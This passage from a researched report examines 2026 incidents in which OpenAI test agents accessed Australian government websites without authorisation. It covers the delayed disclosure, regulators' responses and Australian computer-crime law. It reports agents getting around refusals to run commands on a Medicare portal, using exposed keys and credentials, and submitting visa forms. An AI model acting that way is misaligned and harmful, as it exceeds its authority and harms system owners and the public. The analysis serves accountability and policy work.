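An honest answer to the third question would presumably have included Australia, since OpenAI found the Medicare breach in the same month it was preparing its reply.

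Two senators also called for legislation. Blumenthal argued that OpenAI's control over the terms of the investigation showed the need for mandatory independent audits, which his earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a much more drastic bill, sponsored in the House by Casar, that would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Either bill may struggle to pass. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, an Associated Press story, noted that even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies had failed in Congress over the years.

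### US government websites

In the last week of September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also interacted unexpectedly with several American government websites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI said the models read publicly available information and did not compromise the systems or access any private information or accounts (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

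Engadget reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* that OpenAI's models had "hacked government websites". That is true of the Medicare portal but, according to OpenAI, not of the American sites.

A case involving an Anthropic test model became public in October. The model had filled in 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. A department official said that nobody had processed the applications and that the department's systems were not compromised, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. An agent that submits forms to a public website can waste officials' time or put false records into a government database, even if it has not broken into anything.

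### The Federal Trade Commission

On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry had begun that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency sent the two companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, in mid-October. In demands of more than 50 pages each, the FTC asked for records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reported that the agency also planned to question senior executives under oath.

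These were the most forceful of the federal requests because the FTC can ask a court to enforce them. The FTC could use them to obtain the internal records that neither Casar nor the independent investigators obtained. But it normally keeps such material confidential during an inquiry, so the public may not see it for a long time, if at all.

The agency's legal power is not well suited to these cases. It covers unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers, and neither Hugging Face nor the Census Bureau was harmed as an ordinary customer of a chatbot. The agency could more easily base a case on what the companies told customers about safety, or on how well they protected users' information. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) noted that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties. But for a first violation of the general ban on unfair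 or deceptive practices, the agency usually has to obtain an order and can seek fines only if the company then violates it.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests and the agents hack someone. That would cover the Hugging Face breach, but not obviously the Medicare breach, where the agent's task was to find a statistic.

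### The White House accord

The day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, President Donald Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord promising internal controls and outside reviews of their systems. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary, while Trump said they were "morally" binding. The accord gives no one the power to demand records or impose fines.

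On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to make recommendations. Clayton said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He also rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its developer: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

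The group went further in a statement that month, calling the reporting and fixing of such incidents a national security duty and not a voluntary step. The statement is better read as political pressure than as the new legal requirement some headlines described. UA.News found no mechanism for checking compliance and no penalty for ignoring it, and the group would hardly need to consider mandatory reporting if companies already had to report. The pressure may still have some effect, since Anthropic told the group that the visa activity had stopped.

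### The European Commission's questions

The European Union had a law to rely on, and the European Commission's AI Office gained its powers to enforce it for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission before their public disclosures.

In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set went to leading developers and covered security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the requests rest on Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission require documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models. A company risks a fine if its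 information is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the answers are inadequate, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself.

Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of information requests on 9 October, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Punto Informatico overstated the legal position by calling this an investigation. In November, Virkkunen said that information requests came first and that an investigation could still be opened.

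It is also unclear whether the Act covers models still being tested. A Commission official told journalists that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico thought this broad reading could lead to the first court battles over the law. Even if courts accept it, the reading probably excludes the Medicare breach, which had no obvious effect on the European market.

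On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. The companies had answered the first request, and the office was still analysing their replies. The companies had also reported incidents as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

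### The call led by Finland and Norway

The broadest response was diplomatic. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders signed at first, including the president of the European Commission and the leaders of Germany, Canada and Singapore. Anthony Albanese also signed, days before he told Australians about the Medicare breach.

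The statement refers to AI systems that had recently gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. It says companies should accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It says governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring countries together when models reach certain levels of ability. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

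The comparison is ambitious, because the nuclear agency's inspections rest on agreements with states, whereas this call has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out that the call creates no agency and doesn't define the levels of ability. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. The absence of the United States matters most for these breaches, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. The call also asks for testing before release, which does little about unreleased models that cause harm while a developer is training or testing them.

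### Voluntary commitments or binding rules

Clayton has given the clearest American case against new restrictions. He argues that advanced AI is a national security matter and that the United States should not hold back while other countries continue. He also thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with the harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. His group's charter calls for avoiding regulation that would stifle innovation and competition.

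The argument about other countries is a serious objection to a pause, but a much weaker one to a duty to report breaches, which would take a developer relatively little time. Clayton's comparison with aviation also gives his position little support. The United States did promote aviation and safety together, as he said, but it did so with compulsory licences, inspections and accident reports.

A better argument for the voluntary approach is that it has produced most of what the public knows. OpenAI published a long technical report and gave outsiders more than a thousand unedited transcripts. A company that expects punishment might disclose less, and the investigators themselves worried about discouraging openness. But OpenAI chose the dates, reserved the right to remove material, and faced no legal consequence for leaving Casar's questions unanswered. Blumenthal's case for mandatory audits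 is based on these limits. An auditor with legal powers could have asked for the records from May and June, when the Medicare breach occurred.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, wants binding rules but does not think new ones are the priority. He criticised the Finnish-Norwegian call because a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that Europe and the United States could act immediately by enforcing their existing laws, including those against hacking, and by holding developers liable. He wanted executives to face prison and companies to face fines in the billions. Clayton also considers existing law useful, but he treats it as a reason to avoid new restrictions, while Spielkamp wants prosecutors and regulators to use it against the companies.

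Europe's experience shows the limits of a reporting law. The Commission had binding powers but still learned of some incidents from the news, partly because companies can report only what they have noticed. Even with a reporting duty, Australia would not have learned of the Medicare breach in June, because OpenAI did not find it until August. To get such breaches found sooner, a law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents during training and testing.

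## The Medicare portal breach and how the government learned of it

OpenAI's agent was trying to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a federal statistics agency, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time. Many reports give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in California.

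The best record of the government's response is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled them in Parliament on 23 November after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. Information Age then used them to build a timeline. The messages cover the government's side in far more detail than the company's.

### What the agent reached

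The agent first used the portal to look up statistics, as researchers do. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run its own instructions on the server. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later called the breach "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

OpenAI told Services Australia in its email that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. The agent had also created a small test file on the server and read it back. Some of the statistics it retrieved were not public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model reached patient-level records or personal information, deleted data or kept a way back in. On 24 September, ministers were still telling the public that the agent had seen no individual's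 medical data.

Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister that day, went further and said the system "has not been in any way compromised", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). That is hard to accept for the portal itself, because security staff would normally call a server compromised if an outsider could run instructions on it and write a file to it. Anthony Albanese was more careful, saying the available evidence showed no "broader compromise" of the network, as Cyprus Mail reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

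Sources conflict on whether the agent took any credentials. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that it had, and officials repeated this to Gallagher on 18 September. But Stanciuc, summarising the apology OpenAI published on 28 September, wrote that the agent stole login credentials and internal files.

OpenAI may have found something new in those 18 days. The agent had read the portal's settings, which in older software often include the database password. The summary could also have confused the portal with another Australian agency, where OpenAI's agents did use credentials. Stolen credentials matter because anyone with a working password may be able to return after staff fix the original weakness. If the agent did take credentials, the minister's brief was wrong about one of the main facts behind its reassuring tone.

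### OpenAI's delay

Nobody noticed the breach for 54 days. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, during the review of old runs that followed the Hugging Face breach. (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August.) By early October, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, or 50 million gigabytes, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, according to Information Age. OpenAI was searching old records because its monitoring had missed the intrusion in June, and with that much material it isn't surprising that finding it took weeks.

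The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach and did not tell Australia. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, but he conceded that a partial warning would have been better. He was right, because somebody else could have found the same weakness, and Services Australia needed very few facts to decide whether to take an old statistics site offline.

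Marles travelled to California in early September and met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to discuss working together on AI, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for about three weeks by then, but it is unclear whether Altman knew. Albanese has said the government received no notice of any kind until 10 September.

The email arrived at 2.42 am that day, 83 days after the breach. (TechRadar says 84 days because it counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.) OpenAI sent it to an inbox where members of the public, mostly security researchers, can report weaknesses in the agency's systems. Nobody monitored the inbox around the clock, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

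Albanese called this way of notifying the government unacceptable. OpenAI had better options, since it could have gone directly to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) or used its team in Australia, whom ASD contacted six days later. But outsiders are supposed to report weaknesses to this kind of inbox, and the email offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

The wording was probably as much of a problem as the address. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability" and said that one of its models had "identified" a way to control the server. OpenAI was telling the agency that its own agent had broken in, but a reader could easily take the message for a researcher's bug report. Services Australia staff began as an agency would with a bug report, by trying to confirm that the vulnerability was real.

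### Nine days inside the government

Services Australia's security team found the email in what the documents call a "daily sweep" of the inbox at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. A daily sweep should have found it within about 24 hours, so Thursday's check apparently either missed the email or did not happen.

The team began assessing the report that afternoon, but the timeline records no attempt to confirm the weakness until Monday. Garrett McDonald, the head of information security, then gave other technology executives an "initial heads-up", and analysts in the agency's round-the-clock operations centre worked on the case overnight. On Tuesday 15 September the agency's penetration testers, who try to break into systems with the owner's permission, helped confirm the weakness. The agency told ASD at 5.26 pm. After executives discussed the effects of closing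 the portal, staff took it offline at 6 pm.

The portal had therefore stayed online for more than five and a half days after OpenAI's warning. Some checking was sensible, because anyone could disrupt an agency that closed a service whenever a stranger emailed. But a call to OpenAI could have established whether the email was genuine, and security teams normally treat as urgent a claim that outsiders can run instructions on a server. The weekend seems to have caused more of the delay than the technical work did. The 2024 audit had criticised Services Australia for setting no deadlines for assessing and escalating alerts, and a deadline measured in hours would have helped.

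The news then reached ministers slowly. On Wednesday the agency decided that McDonald would tell Gallagher's office the next day, during a "regular catchup". Once her advisers heard about the breach on Thursday, Gallagher treated it as more pressing than her agency had and asked for an "urgent formal meeting", which took place on Friday.

On Saturday 19 September her staff told the offices of Albanese, Marles and four other members of the government about the breach. The National Office of Cyber Security and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, Michelle McGuinness, also learned of it that day, nine days after the email arrived.

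The AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on the same day. That afternoon someone in Gallagher's office texted McDonald to ask whether the agency had involved the institute. McDonald replied that it had not and offered to do so the following week. Gallagher's representative suggested getting some advice to the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". That reason concerned appearances, and neither of them mentioned that the institute might know something useful about why an agent would behave this way. Kate Conroy, the institute's general manager, contacted McDonald soon afterwards.

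The table divides the 97 days between the breach and the public announcement, using Australian dates.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June – 12 August | 54 days | Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the breach | Both |
| 12 August – 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but did not tell Australia | OpenAI |
| 10 – 11 September | A day and a half | The email sat unread | Services Australia, though OpenAI chose the inbox |
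| 11 – 15 September | 4 days | The agency confirmed the weakness, told ASD and closed the portal | Services Australia |
| 15 – 19 September | 4 days | The agency, ASD and then Gallagher's office worked on the case; the Prime Minister's office did not know | Government |
| 19 – 24 September | 5 days | Albanese's office knew but the public did not | Government |

Albanese's complaint that OpenAI took "way too long" is fair, because the company took twice as long to decide to send an email as the government took to announce the breach after receiving it. But the government also took longer than it needed to, and the agency was responsible for most of the time the portal stayed open after the warning.

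### Why officials rated the breach "low"

Services Australia gave the incident a "low" impact rating on 15 September, the day it confirmed the weakness. A written submission to Gallagher three days later also described the impact as low. It said there was no evidence that anyone had accessed, altered or deleted patient-level records, personal information or credentials, and no evidence of continuing access.

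These points follow the assurances in OpenAI's email almost item by item. The agency had its own reasons to think the damage was small, since the portal held aggregate figures and staff could close it without stopping anyone's Medicare payments. But it settled on "low" before it had finished checking OpenAI's account. On 18 September, its security team was still going through the logs to make sure that the agent had done no more than the company reported.

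The rating was a reasonable measure of harm to patients but a poor guide to who needed to know about the breach. A foreign company's agent had broken into a government server without anyone telling it to, and the company had taken a month to report what it found. Ministers would want to hear about that quickly even if the agent had taken nothing of value. The low rating probably helps explain why McDonald planned to mention the breach at a routine meeting.

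The submission also stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. This most likely referred only to existing duties, and in that narrow sense the officials were right. Australia's rules on notifying people about data breaches concern personal information, which the agent had apparently not reached, and there was no AI regulator for the agency to notify.

Albanese drew the opposite lesson six days later. Information Age reported that he called the incident "a clear illustration of why we are moving to establish Australian standards for AI". He was talking about rules Australia lacked, while the officials had presumably been listing existing ones. The officials did see that the breach might attract attention, and marked the matter as sensitive because of the extensive media coverage of AI security incidents.

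### The failure to detect the breach

Services Australia had not detected the intrusion on its own. At the October hearing, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. In his announcement, Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

The agency had logs to search in September, but probably nothing in them had set off an alert. The agent used the same public interface as ordinary visitors, took a small amount of material and did not disrupt the service. The attack that Hugging Face did notice was far more disruptive.

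This failure also affects how far the assurance that nothing worse happened can be trusted. OpenAI had the agent's records and Services Australia had the server's, and together they are better evidence than either alone. But if the agency missed this intruder, it could have missed others who used the same weakness and had no reason to report it. The published statements contain no evidence of such an intruder.

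In response, the government stopped using the portal. The day after closing it, Services Australia's executives were discussing "longer term options" for its retirement, and Gallagher asked for the data to go to data.gov.au, the government's better-protected site for public data. Albanese had called the portal non-sensitive, and a public data site would be an odd place for sensitive records, although The Queenslander called the Medicare data being moved "sensitive".

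### Who would announce it

By 18 September, Gallagher's staff were worried that OpenAI might publish first. The company had just disclosed six new AI security incidents overseas. It had said it would report incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those that needed a minor investigation within twelve. A staff member asked McDonald whether either deadline applied to the Medicare breach. McDonald said in a later text message that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it "without mutual agreement".

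Such an agreement has a normal security purpose, because publishing details of a weakness before the owner has fixed it helps attackers. The portal was offline by then, but the agency was only just forming a team to deal with flaws in the code behind its Medicare statistics services. The emails suggest that the minister's office was also worried about the timing of the news. If OpenAI had published that Friday, Australians could have learned of the breach from an American company before the prime minister's office knew about it.

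After the news reached Albanese that weekend, he spoke to Altman and expressed Australia's "extreme concern". Albanese announced the breach on the night of 23 September at a press conference in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly. It was already 24 September in Australia, where Marles and Gallagher took questions that day.

### The other Australian websites

Albanese said at the announcement that OpenAI's models might have interacted with three other government websites, those of the AIHW, Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Marles said these interactions appeared "entirely normal" and that the models had reached only public information.

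OpenAI's apology a few days later contradicted him. The table gives the company's account of the three cases, as Stanciuc summarised it.

| Agency | What OpenAI's agents did | When OpenAI told the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Victorian Department of Health | Found an access key that someone had left exposed and used it to download survey totals | 10 September |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Used login credentials embedded in a public crime map to retrieve system settings and logs | 18 September |
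| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Tried to get around access controls; the material they downloaded appears to have been public | 24 September |

OpenAI's version is more credible than Marles's because it is later and more specific, and because a company has little reason to invent misconduct by its own models. Marles may have been repeating an early briefing. His description is closest to the truth for the AIHW, where the agents seem to have obtained nothing private, but they tried to get past the controls there too. OpenAI said the agents took no records about individual patients or crimes from any of the agencies.

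Unlike in the Medicare breach, the agencies in the two state cases had left the means of entry in public view. An agent that uses a key it found on a web page has not defeated any protection to get it, but it has still reached material that an ordinary visitor would not see. The crime bureau's system settings and logs also had no obvious use in answering a statistical question.

OpenAI also notified the agencies at different times. It emailed Services Australia and the Victorian health department on the same day, and told the crime bureau eight days later. The AIHW heard from the company only on the day Albanese's announcement became news in Australia, about six weeks after OpenAI found the activity.

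The number of sites the agents accessed is uncertain. Stanciuc and SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) both list four agencies, two federal and two state. In October, Information Age reported that OpenAI had confirmed access to data in "at least five" federal and state websites. Both counts could be right, because one agency can run several sites, but the higher figure could also include a fifth agency. Kwon said at the time that OpenAI had found no Australian incidents beyond those already public. A later incident in New South Wales led to a report within 48 hours.

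### OpenAI's apology

OpenAI published its apology on 28 September (29 September in Australia). The company admitted that its models had accessed government websites in unauthorised ways and that it should have handled its response better. "We are sorry and working to do better in the future," it wrote.

OpenAI also called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". That fairly describes an agent that breaks into a server while looking up a statistic, but much of the case was familiar. The portal was old, and the two state agencies had left credentials exposed. Companies have long had to decide how soon to warn someone whose system they know to be insecure, and OpenAI needed no new theory of AI behaviour to send that warning in August.

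OpenAI promised to set up a taskforce of outside Australian experts, separate from the government's own. By the end of the year, the group was due to propose better rules for reporting such incidents and ways to secure government systems. OpenAI also offered Australian governments and businesses credits from a US$1 billion cyber defence fund, which it had so far used mainly in the United States. Credits are worth less than cash to an agency that needs to replace an old website, and they presumably commit the recipient to using OpenAI's products.

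Albanese told reporters in Adelaide that the company had been "constructive and open", five days after he called its notification unacceptable. The government had not yet decided who, if anyone, was legally responsible for the breach, but it intended to pursue criminal charges if it could.

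## Whether existing computer-crime law was broken

Richard Marles told reporters that the Medicare breach "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Anthony Albanese sounded more certain, saying there would "obviously be legal consequences", as quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026).

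A person who knowingly did what the agent did would almost certainly have committed a federal crime. But Australia's computer-access offences require proof that somebody intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI did. A prosecution on the known facts would probably fail, although prosecutors could try to rely on the rules on "corporate culture".

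### The restricted-data offence

The federal computer offences are in Part 10.7 of the Criminal Code. Parliament added this part in 2001 to modernise the law and align it with the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention. AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* describes the offences as technology-neutral, meaning that they depend on what an offender intends and causes, regardless of the tools used.

The closest match to the Medicare breach is section 478.1, unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. Under the version in force on the day of the breach (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026), a person commits the offence by intentionally causing access to restricted data, or a change to it, that they know is unauthorised. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

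A company can be guilty of any offence in the Code, including this one, with a fine in place of prison, under a rule reproduced in University of Nottingham's *Criminal responsibility of legal persons*. Under the usual formula for converting prison terms into fines, the maximum here would be roughly A$200,000. OpenAI was spending more than that every day searching its old records, so a conviction would hurt its reputation much more than its finances.

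An offence has physical elements (what happened) and fault elements. The table applies each element to the Medicare breach.

| What a prosecutor must prove | Evidence | Could a prosecutor prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person caused access to data or a change to it | The agent read internal files and created a test file; OpenAI staff had set it to work | Probably |
| The data was restricted | The portal refused some requests, and some of the files and statistics were not public | Probably, for the non-public material |
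| The access or change was unauthorised | Visitors could look up statistics but had no permission to run instructions on the server | Yes |
| The offence reaches conduct abroad | OpenAI is in California, but the agent entered an Australian government server | Yes |
| The person intended to cause the access or change | Staff wanted the agent to find published statistics | Very doubtful |
| The person knew it was unauthorised | OpenAI first recorded the breach in August | Not on the public evidence |

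### Access and authority

The Code defines "access" to include displaying data, copying it or running a program, and "modification" to include adding data. The agent did most of these things, according to OpenAI's email to Services Australia. The small test file probably counts as a modification, even though it did no apparent damage.

Proving that the data was "restricted" is a little harder, because it must sit behind an "access control system". A defence lawyer could argue, though weakly, that a server that would run any visitor's instructions had no working control over its files. A flawed control is still a control, and Information Age reported Albanese as saying that blocks were "clearly coming back" to the agent before it found a way around them. But a charge would have to concern the internal files and unpublished figures, because the public tables were not restricted.

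Under the Code, access is unauthorised if the person who causes it is not entitled to do so. The access here was plainly unauthorised, because Services Australia had not invited anyone to run commands on its server. An ulterior purpose alone does not make access unauthorised, so OpenAI committed no offence merely by using public statistics to train or test a commercial model.

The two state cases would raise similar questions. Part 10.7 leaves state computer offences in place, and those in Victoria and New South Wales have much the same elements. The agencies had left the key and login credentials exposed, but a password still restricts access to data even after someone has published the password by mistake.

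### Conduct in California

OpenAI's location would not defeat a charge. Part 10.7 uses the Code's "category A" rules on conduct abroad, which cover a foreigner who acts entirely overseas if a result of the conduct occurs at least partly in Australia. Here the result is access to an Australian government server. The foreigner has a defence if there is no corresponding offence where they acted, but the United States and California both criminalise unauthorised computer access.

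The 2001 version of the offence also required a federal link. According to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Cybercrime Act 2001* (2001), a prosecutor had to show that the data was on a federal government computer, that someone held it for the federal government, or that the offender used a telecommunications service. Parliament has since dropped this requirement, which the Medicare breach would have met.

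### Who caused the access

An AI model cannot commit the offence, because the Code applies to people and to bodies such as companies. A prosecutor has to look for a person behind the model.

The prosecutor would have a fairly good case on causation. A person causes unauthorised access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it. OpenAI's staff gave the agent its task and its internet access, and it would never have reached the portal without them.

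It may be harder to identify one responsible employee. Some people trained the model, others built the test, and software may have generated the question about skin medicines. An engineer who started a batch of thousands of runs contributed to this one, but so did many colleagues.

OpenAI could reply that the model's decision to break in was the real cause. Courts sometimes find that another person's free and informed choice breaks the link between a defendant's act and the harm, but a model is not a person in law. Its lack of legal personality therefore helps the prosecution prove causation, though it also creates most of the difficulty in proving intention and knowledge.

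### What the staff intended and knew

Under the Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about, or if they are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The offence requires an intention to cause the particular access that was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff meant the agent to find published figures, and few courts would treat that as an intention to read a server's internal settings, though a prosecutor could argue that the staff meant the agent to get data from government websites and that it did.

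Even if a court accepted the argument, the prosecutor would also have to prove knowledge, which under the Code means awareness. Someone whose conduct helped cause the access must have known, when they acted, that it was or would be unauthorised. OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August, and learning of it then can't prove that anyone had the required knowledge in June.

Blaine Hattie, a lawyer at Sutton Laurence King, similarly told Information Age that AI agents were "a poor fit for offences of this kind" because they cannot hold intent or knowledge. He added that it would be very difficult to prove fault by the person or company behind an agent if the agent acted in ways its operator did not direct or foresee. He did not say whether anyone had committed an offence.

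The public evidence is incomplete, however, because OpenAI has not published its internal messages about this agent. If a message from June showed that an engineer saw the agent getting into the portal and let it continue, it would greatly strengthen a case against that engineer, at least for any access that followed.

### Recklessness and the other computer offences

Other offences in Part 10.7 carry much longer sentences, but none avoids the problem:

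- Section 477.1 covers unauthorised access by someone who intends to commit or help a serious offence. Nobody appears to have had such a plan.
- Section 477.2 covers unauthorised changes to data by someone who is reckless about whether they will impair it or access to it. It carries up to ten years in prison.
- Section 477.3 covers unauthorised interference with electronic communications. The agent did not disrupt the portal.
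- Section 478.3 covers possession of data with the intention that someone use it in a serious computer offence. A model capable of hacking might count as "data", but OpenAI would also need that intention.

Section 477.2 looks the most useful because it requires only recklessness about the damage, which is easier to prove than intention. A person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk and take it when doing so is unjustifiable in the circumstances they know about. The prosecutor must still prove that the person knew the change was unauthorised, and it would be hard to show a substantial risk of damage from one small test file.

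### From the staff to the company

Part 2.5 of the Code sets the rules for holding a company criminally responsible. It applies to most federal offences unless a special rule replaces it, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Part 2.5 Corporate criminal responsibility*. Part 10.7 has no special rule for companies, so Part 2.5 would apply to OpenAI.

The physical side is straightforward. The conduct of an "employee, agent or officer" counts as the company's own if that person acts within the scope of their job or authority. An AI agent isn't an "agent" in the legal sense, which means a person with authority to act for another. But the prosecutor doesn't need it to be one, since OpenAI's employees launched it as part of their work.

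The company must also have the fault elements. Part 2.5 attributes intention or knowledge to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can try to show that authorisation or permission through the company's leaders or its culture.

#### Directors and senior managers

A prosecutor could show that OpenAI's board, or a "high managerial agent", knowingly took part in the offence or permitted it. The Attorney-General's Department defines a high managerial agent as someone whose duties are so responsible that their conduct can fairly represent the company's policy. A head of research might qualify, but an engineer who runs tests probably would not.

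This route fails on the known facts, because no published document shows that a senior person at OpenAI approved a break-in or knew that one was happening. Showing that a manager recklessly allowed agents onto the internet would not be enough either. Section 478.1 requires intention or knowledge, and for such offences Part 2.5 does not let prosecutors rely on recklessness by the board or a senior manager.

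#### Corporate culture

The culture rules are more promising for a prosecutor because they don't require finding one guilty executive. A company can be at fault if its culture encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law in question, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. "Culture" includes the policies, practices and attitudes of the whole company or of one part of it, so a prosecutor could concentrate on OpenAI's research teams.

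The argument would be roughly that OpenAI trained its models to keep trying when they met obstacles, then sent one to government websites without its usual safeguards and without anyone watching, and that staff treated rule-breaking by agents as a technical nuisance and let tests continue. Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT University's computing school, gave this some support when she told Information Age that calling the breach "misaligned" was a bit disingenuous, because the models "are programmed to overcome obstacles".

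It would still be a difficult case. Training a model to persist is different from encouraging it to break into computers, and OpenAI could point to its own search for past breaches as evidence that it took compliance seriously. The wording is also a problem, because the company must have permitted "the commission of the offence", which seems to assume that somebody committed one. If no employee intended the access or knew it was unauthorised, a prosecutor would have to persuade the court that a bad culture alone can establish both states of mind.

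Australian courts have rarely dealt with these provisions, so nobody can be sure how they would rule. When the attorney-general asked the Australian Law Reform Commission (2020) to review corporate criminal responsibility, the reasons given included the complexity of Part 2.5 and the difficulty of using it to attribute liability. Kerr, a lawyer, argues in *Caught in the Act* that the current rules do not easily fit organisations that act through computer programs, systems and collective decisions. He was writing about banks, but the point applies at least as well to a company that runs billions of automated tests.

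#### Negligence

Corporate negligence would fit the facts much better. The law firm Allens' guide *What kind of individual wrongdoing could cause a corporation to be held* (2022) explains that prosecutors can add together the conduct of any number of employees to prove negligence. They can rely on inadequate management or supervision, or on a failure to get important information to the people who needed it. OpenAI's delay in finding the breach and the missing safeguards would be relevant.

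Criminal negligence still requires conduct that falls so far below reasonable care, and creates such a high risk, that it deserves criminal punishment. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, thinks OpenAI could easily have prevented the breaches, and told Information Age that the solution could be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would also have prevented the agent from doing its research task, so a court would be more interested in measures such as blocking suspicious requests or stopping an agent after repeated refusals.

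But a court would never reach that question, because prosecutors can add up employees' conduct only to prove negligence, and no offence in Part 10.7 has negligence as the fault element for unauthorised access.

#### Commission through another

The Code also covers people who commit crimes through someone else, which the original version called "innocent agency". In a standard example, an adult sends a young child to steal. The child is not guilty, but the law treats the adult as the thief.

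The rule doesn't cover an AI agent in the child's place, because it concerns the conduct of "another person", which excludes a model. Even if the rule did cover a model, it would still require the person behind the act to have the fault elements, as the adult in the example does by wanting the theft. A prosecutor doesn't need the rule against somebody who deliberately sends an AI agent to break into a website, because that person is using a tool and section 478.1 applies to them directly.

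Complicity, which means helping or encouraging somebody else's crime, is no better a basis for liability, because it normally depends on another person having committed the offence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the example of a user who enlists an AI agent and several human helpers to assist with a bank robbery. If the user drops the plan, the developer and the helpers are generally not liable as accessories. In the Medicare case, nobody had planned a crime in the first place.

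### Knowledge from earlier incidents

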